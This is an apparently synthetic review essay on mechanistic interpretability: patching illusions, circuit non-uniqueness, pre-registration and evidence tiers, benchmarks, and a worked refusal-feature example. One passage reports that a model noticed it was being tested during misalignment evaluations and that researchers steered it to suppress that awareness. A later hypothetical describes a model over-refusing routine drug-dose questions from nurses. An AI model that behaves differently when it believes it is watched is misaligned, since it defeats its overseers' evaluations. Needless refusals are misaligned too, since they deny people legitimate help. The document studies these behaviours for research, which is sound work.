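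### A patch that opens a new pathway

Activation patching can create the pathway it appears to find. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this for patches along a single direction. Such a patch replaces the activation's component along that direction with the component from another run, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Even if the output then changes as predicted, the model may not normally use this direction to carry the information.

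A toy network with three hidden units shows how that conclusion can fail:

1. On input x, the hidden units take the values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so it always equals x.
2. The first unit is *disconnected*: it varies with the input but cannot affect the output. The second is *dormant*: it could affect the output but is always 0. The third unit carries the signal.
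3. The researcher patches along the direction halfway between the first two units, from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The two runs differ along this direction only because the first unit differs.
4. The patch spreads this difference over both units, so the hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1).
5. The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, exactly as if the network had received a 5.

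Patching either of the first two units alone leaves the output at 1. Patching along their combined direction changes the output because the disconnected unit varies with the input and the dormant unit can affect the output. The network never uses this route without patching.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They patched between sentences that mention the two names in opposite orders, which should make the model favour the wrong name. They used *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction step by step until patching along it changes the output as much as possible. They applied it to the layer-8 MLP, a block of neurons that seemed to contribute little to this task in Wang and colleagues' analysis. They also applied it just after layer 8 to the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

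The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

| What the researchers patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction they found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

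In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects, as expected if the direction carries the signal. In the MLP, most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself, and patching the entire MLP slightly helps the model predict the right name.

The researchers had already evaluated the direction on sentences with different names, objects and templates, so retesting on fresh data would not have exposed the problem. A comparison with a randomised network would have exposed it, because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

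They found a similar pattern for facts. Patching along one direction could make a model complete a sentence about the Eiffel Tower with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. This also helps explain why researchers could edit a fact by changing a layer where the model didn't seem to store it, and it means that a successful edit doesn't show where the fact was stored.

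### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

Wu and colleagues first apply the removal test to the toy network's third unit, which both sides accept really carries the signal. Moving the hidden values along (0, −1, 2) never changes the output, because 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 0, and the third unit's direction lies partly along that line. When they remove the part along that line and patch with the remainder, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. The real direction keeps 20% of its effect, so it would count as an illusion under this test.

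That result depends on scaling, because the reply uses the remainder at its reduced length. The formula in the original paper requires rescaling it to length 1, which makes the output 5. But the remainder of the illusory direction then also gives 5, because this network's output depends on only one direction. So in the toy network, the test either fails the real direction or passes both. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction take the role of the real one. They argue that the distinction is meaningful in a transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix components that have different functions.

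Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They report figures of about 85% in their own work on another model. The original paper answers that several components share this signal, so a component that shifts the model's preference by half matters even if it can't change the answer alone. The objection is weaker for factual recall, where the patches did change the answer.

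The remaining disagreement is about identifiability. The MLP may play no part in the task, or it may contain two directions that both carry the names' positions and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues admit that both accounts fit the evidence, but they consider cancellation unlikely because the same argument would apply to almost every MLP layer between two communicating components, and because the effect also appears with random weights. These are good plausibility arguments for their account, but no experiment in the paper rules out cancellation.

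Later work extended the concern from single directions to whole algorithms. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that existing methods for matching algorithms to activations can, in general, find an explanation in a random network. A high interchange score for one algorithm therefore doesn't rule out an equally high score for an incompatible one.

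### One task under thousands of settings

A researcher looking for a circuit usually sees only the one her settings produce. Mahale (2026) tested how much the settings matter for GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a preprint from August. Mahale asks whether circuits could serve as evidence in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. For that purpose, two competent analysts should reach compatible conclusions.

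Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run and took every setting from a published implementation. The grid combined:

- seven objectives for the circuit search
- seven ways of ablating the rest of the model, five of which also needed one of four kinds of corrupted prompt
- four metrics and three thresholds for deciding how large a circuit to keep
- two versions of the prompts and five random seeds for sampling them.

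There were 18,480 combinations. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these, so the remaining 7,561 produced a claim.

A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about whether it lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or widely distributed. Two combinations drawn at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, covering 41.1% of the results, was that the circuit was widely distributed and lay mainly in the early layers. The next, at 28.5%, was that it was sparse and lay mainly in the late layers.

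| What every analyst has in common | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size | 27.5% |
| Circuit size, with size left out of the statement | 27.1% |

Agreeing on a metric reduces disagreement more than agreeing on any other setting, but most of the disagreement remains. Circuit size matters much more, though it isn't a setting because the metric and threshold determine it. Much of the 73.2% disagreement comes from comparing small circuits with large ones, so the 27.1% in the last row is a better measure of whether analysts agree on where the behaviour happens. Disagreement between random circuits of matched size was 38.2% on this measure, so the search does find something, but 27.1% would still be a lot of disagreement between two auditors.

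The 73.2% is not the probability that two real analysts would disagree, because the grid gives unusual settings the same weight as popular ones, while real analysts would probably favour the popular ones. One metric also accounts for 52% of the surviving results instead of the planned 25%, because the other three usually yielded no circuit.

A third of the surviving circuits have only ten edges, and the smallest circuits were about 51% accurate. If "correct" means preferring the right one of two names, that is no better than guessing, and a careful analyst would not offer such a circuit as an explanation. But the 27.1% figure includes very large circuits, which always led to the same statement. When the statement also includes size, pairs of same-sized circuits with 2,000 edges or fewer led to different statements between 34% and 58% of the time.

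The statements might differ even though the circuits do the same thing, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found when it varied the inputs to a circuit search. In Mahale's study, half of all circuit pairs shared no more than about 4% of their edges. Mahale tested whether the circuits in a pair behaved alike by checking whether they were right on the same prompts. They agreed on 60% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015. Kappa stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, so near-chance accuracy in the smallest circuits can't fully explain the low value. The largest circuits agreed on 92% of prompts because they were nearly always right.

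This single-author preprint covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it, and acknowledges that the result may not hold for larger models. The study is strong evidence that settings can change a conclusion about this much-studied circuit, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens elsewhere.

### Whether papers state their assumptions

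Inferring a mechanism from a successful intervention requires assumptions. For instance, patching along a direction identifies the pathway a model uses only if the patch doesn't activate another pathway. Economists commonly state such assumptions when they make causal claims, and in *Position* (May 2026), Lin and Liu argue that interpretability researchers should too. They object to papers that treat a good validation score, such as high faithfulness, as proof that the assumptions hold.

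They support this with an audit of ten papers, chosen to cover four kinds of method. None had a section devoted to its identifying assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions informally and four stated none. By the audit's criteria, five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without separating the two questions, three did so in part, and two kept the questions separate, including the paper on the patching illusion.

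One person coded all ten papers, and some of the judgements are disputable. The audit records no test that could count against Wang and colleagues' assumptions, but they searched for subsets of heads that would show their circuit was incomplete, and found some. It also attributes Bricken and colleagues' features to GPT-2, although the features came from a one-layer model trained at Anthropic.

In an extension to 30 papers, two people working independently again found no dedicated section on assumptions. But they had only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely reveal such a section, so the 0 out of 30 adds almost no evidence to the earlier 0 out of 10.

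How many papers substitute validation for identification depends on the coding rule. Under the stricter rule, which resolved disagreements between coders in the paper's favour, 19 of the 30 papers did so, compared with 26 under the more permissive rule. Agreement between coders (kappa) was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu say that their sample can't be used to estimate how common the practice is. The audit does show that prominent papers leave important assumptions unstated, and the argument for stating them doesn't depend on the count.

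Work on sparse autoencoders often assumes, without saying so, that the features in a dictionary are the model's own basic units. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Some features in the larger dictionary also broke down into combinations of features from the smaller one. At least one of the dictionaries therefore cannot be a complete list of basic units.

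### What non-uniqueness leaves standing

In the two-pathway system, "A reproduces the output when B is set to 0" is a true existence claim about a sufficient circuit. It remains true if B also reproduces the output when A is set to 0, because B is then another sufficient circuit. "The system computes its output through A" leaves out half of what happens. This is a claim that A is *the* mechanism, so one equally good rival is enough to undermine it.

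The existence claim has to specify the ablation. If the researcher set B to 1 instead of 0, the output would always be 1, and A alone would no longer reproduce the system.

The same distinction applies to the other cases. Each of the 85 XOR circuits computes XOR. Patching GPT-2's layer-8 MLP reduces the preference for the correct name, whether or not the model ever uses that route. Leask's result casts doubt on treating a dictionary's features as the units the model itself uses, but the evidence that one feature responds to Arabic script and affects predictions of Arabic doesn't require the dictionary to be unique.

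A researcher can also claim whatever is common to all the explanations that fit the evidence. Every faithful circuit in the two-pathway system contains A or B, so she can say that the output needs at least one of them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of fitting explanations instead of whichever one the search happened to return.

Claims that a component is *not* involved are much more vulnerable. An equivalence test on ablating A would pass even though A is half of the mechanism. This result is evidence that the system doesn't need A, but not that it doesn't use A.

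### Unique or useful

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to be unique. Realists hold that a trained network implements a particular algorithm and that interpretability should find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours a more pragmatic view but points out that realists have the most reason to care about identifiability, since they need evidence that singles out the true algorithm.

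One realist response is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. This can reduce the number of candidates, but it cannot separate A from B in the two-pathway system, and Méloux and colleagues report that it didn't leave a single explanation in their networks either. They also doubt that one extra node is reason enough to dismiss an entirely different explanation.

Pragmatists judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict or control the model. Méloux and colleagues interpret the dispute over patching this way. A direction found by distributed alignment search can be useful for changing a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't normally use it, so the two sides partly wanted different things. Méloux and colleagues add that physicists have long accepted rival descriptions. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but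 make the same predictions.

The comparison with physics works only for explanations that are equivalent for every use. Explanations based on circuits A and B make the same predictions as long as nobody intervenes, but they imply different ways to control the system. An engineer who believes the system works through B will remove B to stop it from outputting 1, and find that nothing has changed. If the output were harmful and she had tested only whether B was sufficient to produce it, she might have expected the removal to work.

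So pragmatists need some identifiability too, though less than realists do. An engineer who wants to steer a model needs only one direction that works reliably on the inputs she cares about. If she wants to remove a capability, her evidence has to rule out every explanation under which the capability would survive. An auditor needs competent analysts to agree at least on the statement that goes on record, and Mahale's results for GPT-2 small show far less agreement than that.

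## Rules proposed for judging a demonstration

According to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), the field has no widely enforced standards for auditing experiments. The standards below are all proposals, and a paper that ignores them can still pass peer review.

Peer review alone does little to settle whether an explanation is correct. Lan and colleagues give the example of two peer-reviewed studies that offered credible-looking but contradictory explanations of how small networks learn group operations, a generalised kind of arithmetic. A third study later concluded that each was partly right, and that their methods had made them impossible to compare directly.

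### Committing in advance

*Pre-registration* means recording a prediction and the analysis that will test it before collecting the data, so that the researcher can't adjust either one to fit the results. Bugaud, in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, builds a whole pipeline around it. The work appeared at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026, and the pipeline, Predict-Intervene-Validate or PIV, has three stages:

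1. **Predict.** The researcher derives a prediction from the mechanism and registers it before generating any test data. She then tests it on models that played no part in developing it.
2. **Intervene.** She changes the mechanism, for instance by editing weights or holding an activation at a fixed value, and compares the result with controls. She also varies the strength of the change to see whether the effect varies with it.
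3. **Validate.** She checks that the claim still holds in a new setting, without retuning anything.

Bugaud tested the pipeline on a mechanism in Elman networks, which are simple networks that read a sequence one step at a time. The mechanism involves dimensions of the networks' internal state that don't vary with the input. The predictions had an AUC of 0.97 on 300 new networks. At the cut-off fixed in advance, 97.8% of the positive predictions were right, and they identified 92% of the positive cases. Editing the mechanism broke the behaviour in all 393 cases, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. If the 393 cases are independent, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the rate at which editing breaks the behaviour is 99.2%.

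Bugaud also rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses because they missed their registered thresholds. That is reassuring, since a threshold that every hypothesis passes is useless. But two survivors out of 15 are weak evidence on their own. If all 15 hypotheses were false and each had a 5% chance of passing, two or more would pass by luck about 17% of the time, so the later stages have to supply the remaining evidence.

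PIV is meant for claims about a population of models, so a mechanism seen in only one network would fail it. Researchers can train 300 small recurrent networks to apply it, but training 300 copies of a commercial language model to test one feature would take too much compute.

Fixing thresholds is a less demanding form of commitment, and it can go wrong. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, Jordan McCann set four thresholds for a complete description of a two-layer transformer that checks whether brackets match. The description came from the trained model's own weights.

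| What the test compares | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the description and the model (KL divergence) | below 0.0001 | 1.74 times the limit |
| Weights (largest squared error) | below 0.001 | 0, by construction |
| Predicted and measured effects of patching (correlation) | above 0.99 | passes automatically |
| Predicted and measured effects of ablation (correlation) | above 0.99 | passes automatically |

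The description failed the only test it could have failed. McCann had planned to predict the patching effects with a quick approximation, but in three of five training runs the predictions correlated negatively with the measurements. The replacement method is mathematically guaranteed to give the measured effect, apart from rounding. The threshold stayed at 0.99, but the test became impossible to fail. McCann reports all this and treats the passes as checks on the software. A reader who saw only "three of four pre-registered thresholds met" would get a very different impression.

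Researchers should register the method of measurement as well as the threshold, and should be able to describe a result that would miss the threshold.

Pre-registration is also hard to apply to exploratory research. The researchers who found rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku could not have registered that result, because they expected the opposite. They could still have registered the follow-up test, where committing in advance matters most. For cases where a fixed sample size is impractical, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes intervention tests that remain valid when a researcher monitors the results as they arrive or directs the test towards suspected failures.

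### Grading the evidence

Mechanistic Validity, a website whose taxonomy dates from May 2026, sorts claims about circuits and their components into five tiers. Pass-or-fail rules, by contrast, give the same result to a claim with one good experiment and a claim with none if both fall short. The taxonomy is modeled partly on GRADE, a system doctors use to rate the certainty of medical evidence.

| Tier | What a claim needs, beyond the tier below | Example on the site |
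|---|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a falsifiable prediction and a measurement | Probes with no intervention |
| Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism changes the behaviour more than removing a random set of the same size | The indirect-object circuit |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism alone reproduces the behaviour, and its effect is specific and consistent | The greater-than circuit |
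| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result extends to new prompts or model sizes | Induction heads, the strongest candidate |
| Validated (within scope) | Every component's function is known, and a new numerical prediction has come true | A toy model that does modular addition |

A claim must meet every requirement of a tier to enter it. Under the weakest-link rule in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, a claim with unreliable measurement stays at "Proposed" however good its other evidence is. Claims can also move down. The indirect-object circuit's faithfulness falls below 50% when researchers replace activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts instead of averages, so the site counts the circuit's sufficiency as unproven.

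Two verdicts are outside the ladder. "Disconfirmed" applies when a prediction of the mechanism fails or the mechanism turns out to be an artefact of the measurement. "Underdetermined" applies when several explanations fit about equally well. The site's example is the docstring circuit, which might track which variable belongs to which argument or just copy from a fixed position. Testing it on prompts where these two explanations predict different outputs would distinguish them.

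The most practical part may be the list in Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* of what to report for that tier: the ablation method, the effect size with a confidence interval, the effect of a random control set, the full model's performance, and whether anyone has tested sufficiency or specificity. A paper can report all of this in two or three sentences.

I'm less convinced by the order of the tiers. A mechanism has to be necessary to move above "Proposed", but a network with a backup pathway may still work when either pathway is removed. In the two-pathway system from the previous section, A would therefore stay in "Proposed", alongside a probe that nobody has tested causally. The greater-than circuit has the opposite problem. It sits on the third tier, which doesn't require minimality, even though Shi and colleagues could remove about half of its edges with little loss.

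### What a good explanation has to do

Other proposals are about the explanation itself. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability should become a way of evaluating models, and that its claims must first be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim about a feature specifies a stable unit, the effect of intervening on it, and what would count as failure. This requirement rules out attention maps and other pictures that suggest an explanation without predicting anything.

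Under the proposed rules, an interpretation is reproducible if it still holds when the data changes, which is a stricter test than getting the same number twice. Suppose a translation model chooses the masculine form for "the doctor" in Spanish. One neuron drives that choice, and a researcher wants to know whether the model assumes that doctors are men. If every doctor in her data is male and every male is a doctor, the neuron could represent either "doctor" or "male", and she needs sentences about male nurses or female doctors to find out which.

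Before a model is released, predictive claims help researchers anticipate which inputs will cause trouble. Prediction is the hardest of the three requirements to satisfy with an explanation made up afterwards.

Lee and colleagues want methods to identify the same mechanism consistently across runs. Applied strictly, this reproducibility requirement would reject some true existence claims, since a feature that forms in only one training run out of ten is still a real feature of the model that run produced. The requirement makes sense for their purpose, because an evaluator can't rely on a tool that finds a fault only some of the time.

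Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define a mechanistic explanation as one that is about the model itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a step-by-step causal chain, and makes testable predictions. They also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from *explanatory faithfulness*, where the intermediate steps match too.

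Matching the intermediate steps is a better test but doesn't guarantee a unique answer. More than one algorithm perfectly matched Méloux and colleagues' small XOR network.

For choosing between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, collect a list of "virtues" from the philosophy of science. They single out simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important for deciding between rivals. Fruitfulness is the probability that the explanation E gives to data nobody had when they proposed it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the score

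log P(data | E) − k(E),

where k(E) measures the explanation's complexity. The first term rewards fit and the second penalises every extra clause.

Suppose a researcher claims that steering with a feature makes a model refuse 95% of requests. The steered model answers all three of her requests for recipes, so she considers adding "except for recipes, which it answers 95% of the time". This raises the probability of each of the three answers from 0.05 to 0.95, which improves the fit by 3 × log₂(19), or about 13 bits. If the exception takes 20 bits to state, the score goes down and she should leave it out. If the model had answered ten recipe requests and refused none, the fit would improve by about 42 bits and she should add the exception.

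This gives a precise meaning to the complaint that someone is patching up a theory. But the figure of 20 bits depends on the language in which the researcher writes her explanation, and there is no agreed language for describing neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank the same explanations differently. Two reviewers who prefer different explanations could therefore both cite the formula in support. I think the formula is useful mostly because it makes a researcher state what her explanation gains from each added exception.

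### Auditing the experiments

Lan and colleagues focus more on who does the checking. They want a public platform where people can post failed replications, partial results and small corrections, most of which now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. Researchers would debate proposed guidelines there, and those that survived the debate could go to professional auditors. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn anyone following a claim if one of those assumptions was refuted.

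Some of their starter guidelines are:

- test on random or complete sets of data, and report the negative cases
- run the method on a null baseline, such as a random model or scrambled labels, and check that it does worse
- follow up a probe with a causal intervention
- repeat activation patching with several sets of prompts
- for a feature said to represent a concept, look for cases where the concept is present and the feature is silent.

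A study that showed only three attractive examples, for instance, would fail such an audit. But Lan and colleagues don't want a pass to count as proof of quality, and say that nobody should trust the system until people have tested and refined it. They had not yet recruited users for the platform, which is a serious gap because the plan relies on researchers doing checks for which they currently get little credit.

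Lin and Liu's proposal that papers disclose their causal assumptions would help such auditors, who could then see what to attack.

Barez and colleagues offer auditors a protocol with five headings: whether a method's importance scores agree with the effects of interventions, how much of the behaviour it explains, how stable the findings are, whether they are causally valid, and whether they help people understand the model. The last is the unusual one. People predict the model's behaviour on new inputs with and without the explanation, and the benefit is

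P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without it).

If this difference is zero, the explanation hasn't helped anyone predict the model, even if it sounds illuminating. The protocol requires researchers to report all five results, including unfavourable ones. Barez and colleagues concede that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that the full set of tests may require too many resources for large studies.

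Fazl Barez is the survey's lead author and a co-author of both the Lee and Lan papers, so agreement among the three is weaker support than agreement among three independent groups would be.

### Testing methods where the answer is known

All these rules would be easier to judge if researchers could check their results against a known answer. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording did something like this for neuroscience by applying its standard methods, including ablation, to the 6502 microprocessor, a chip from early home computers that engineers understand completely. The results looked plausible but did not show how the chip works.

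The equivalent in interpretability is a transformer compiled from a short program, like the two synthetic transformers in Shi and colleagues' tests. A researcher can run a new circuit-finding method on many compiled networks and count its mistakes.

Suppose a method finds the right circuit in 19 out of 20 compiled networks. The exact 95% interval for its success rate runs from 75% to nearly 100%. That is decent evidence about compiled networks but no evidence about trained ones, because the sample included none.

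The difference can be large. McCann compared a hand-written solution to the bracket task with what training produced:

| | Hand-written solution | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in use | 3 | 8 |
| Neurons in use | 15 | 256 in each layer |

Some of the eight heads contribute almost nothing, and one search method kept only six. Still, the trained network uses hundreds of neurons for a job that a person would assign to fifteen. A method that works when each variable has its own location may fail when the variables are spread across a whole layer. McCann points out that a compiled network reflects what its programmer wrote, which may differ from what a trained model does.

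A description of one trained network may not apply to another trained for the same task. McCann used the description of one network to predict the effects of interventions on others. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, far below the required 0.99, even after aligning the networks and giving them all the same input and output weights. The description was accurate for the original network but specific to its coordinates.

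One compromise is to train a network while forcing it to follow a chosen algorithm, as the benchmark InterpBench does. The result looks more like an ordinary model, though the forcing may make the network unusually tidy. If researchers train it in the ordinary way instead, they can't be certain which algorithm it learned. I don't see a way to avoid this trade-off completely, so the best option is to test on several kinds of network that are unrealistic in different ways.

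Other benchmarks use ordinary trained models and score something researchers can observe without knowing the full mechanism. Barez and colleagues list four. MIB has standard tasks for finding circuits and causal variables. RAVEL swaps activations between inputs to test whether a method has located a given concept. AxBench measures how well a method steers a model towards a concept, and SAEBench combines reconstruction scores for sparse autoencoders with practical tasks such as removing gender bias. Good scores on these benchmarks are more relevant to real models but are weaker evidence that an explanation is right, because a method can steer a model well through a pathway the model never uses on its own.

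### Discoveries or useful tools

Researchers also disagree about whether to judge demonstrations by scores at all. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed the programme of an ICML workshop around the debate between "ambitious" researchers, who want to reverse-engineer models, and "pragmatic" ones, who want results they can use.

Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, consider qualitative discoveries the best way to judge a method, with good reason. A benchmark can only contain questions its designers know how to score, and the most valuable findings are those nobody thought to ask about. A designer who shared the Haiku team's expectations would not have included a question about planned rhymes. Existing scores have also performed poorly; for example, Heap and colleagues' automated ratings differed little between a large trained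 model and a random one, although the two models' features were plainly different.

The objection is that people are bad judges of their own discoveries. A method that produced one true surprise and twenty convincing mistakes would seem successful until someone checked all twenty-one results. The Haiku team checked its published cases by intervening in the model, and disclosed how often its method gave no satisfying insight. A method's reputation depends on this kind of follow-up, which takes much longer than finding a good example.

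In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind recommends choosing a *proxy task*, something measurable today that stands in for a goal that matters later. If a technique doesn't help with the task, the researchers try something else. His interpretability team aims to explore out of curiosity for about two weeks before looking for such a task.

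Nanda's favourite example involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did perfectly in Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour but had often noticed that it was being tested. The researchers subtracted activations on prompts about talking to a real user from activations on prompts about being tested. They used the resulting vector to make the model less inclined to think it was in an evaluation, and could then rerun the tests. This took almost no understanding of the model's mechanisms, and Nanda thinks it was more useful than years of ambitious reverse-engineering.

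Proxy tasks also changed his team's view of sparse autoencoders. In early 2024 the team was improving reconstruction scores without learning whether the technique was useful. When it switched to practical tasks, the autoencoders did well at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simple probes and steering vectors beat them when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. This finding is much more useful than "the features look interpretable", and the team could reach it only by including the simple methods in the comparison.

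The case for this standard is strong because a practical task can show that a researcher's method performs worse than one that takes ten lines of code, and that result is hard to explain away.

But a useful intervention doesn't prove the explanation offered for it, as the dispute over Makelov and colleagues' patches shows. To conclude from the Sonnet result that the model now behaves as it would with real users, a researcher has to show that the vector changed the model's belief about being tested and didn't just disturb the model. Lan and colleagues add that someone still has to define what "works" means. A steering method can do well on a benchmark that leaves out the cases that matter in deployment.

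Usefulness is a poor test of an existence claim. The Arabic-script feature in Anthropic's one-layer model would still exist if nobody found a use for it.

### One refusal feature under three standards

Suppose a researcher amplifies a feature on 100 fresh harmless requests and the model refuses 80 of them. It refuses 2 without amplification, and at most 6 when she amplifies any one of 20 random features by the same amount. When she ablates the feature on 100 dangerous requests, refusals fall only from 96 to 95. As a baseline, she builds a steering vector from the average difference between dangerous and harmless requests. This vector makes the model refuse 95 of the 100 harmless requests, with text as fluent as when she amplifies the feature.

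"Amplifying this feature makes this model refuse harmless requests" is now about as secure as an existence claim gets. The three standards give it a much cooler reception, because each is looking at a larger claim:

| Standard | Claim it would assess | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PIV | Models trained this way have a feature that causes refusals | Not established: one model |
| Mechanistic Validity | The model refuses by means of this feature | Proposed |
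| Practical usefulness | The feature is a good way to cause refusals | No: a simpler method does better |

If she had predicted that ablation would reduce refusals, Mechanistic Validity would allow the harsher verdict "Disconfirmed". I would be more hesitant to use it here, because other components may take over the feature's role when she removes it.

The verdicts start to differ when she collects more evidence. Suppose she registers a fixed recipe for finding the feature and trains 30 new models, and amplifying the feature causes refusals in every one. Random features do nothing, stronger amplification causes more refusals, and the recipe works on larger models without retuning. This evidence satisfies PIV's three stages, and the 30 successes support a success rate of at least 90% among models trained this way. But the steering vector is still the better tool, and the claim hasn't moved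 on Mechanistic Validity's ladder because removing the feature still does nothing.

She might instead look at which ordinary requests activate the feature, and find that it responds to drug names. Nurses have been complaining that the model won't answer routine questions about doses. If ablating the feature stops those refusals, the feature has passed a practical test that the steering vector couldn't have helped with, because nobody knew beforehand that drug names were the problem. If random features of the same size don't have the same effect, the narrower claim that the feature causes refusals of drug questions also reaches Mechanistic Validity's second tier. PIV would still require new models, because the claim is about only one.

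Lee and colleagues would also want to check that it works outside chat-formatted text before anyone called it a refusal feature. They cite a refusal feature that was found with chat-formatted text and failed to generalise to ordinary web text, and the nurses' questions all came through a chat window.
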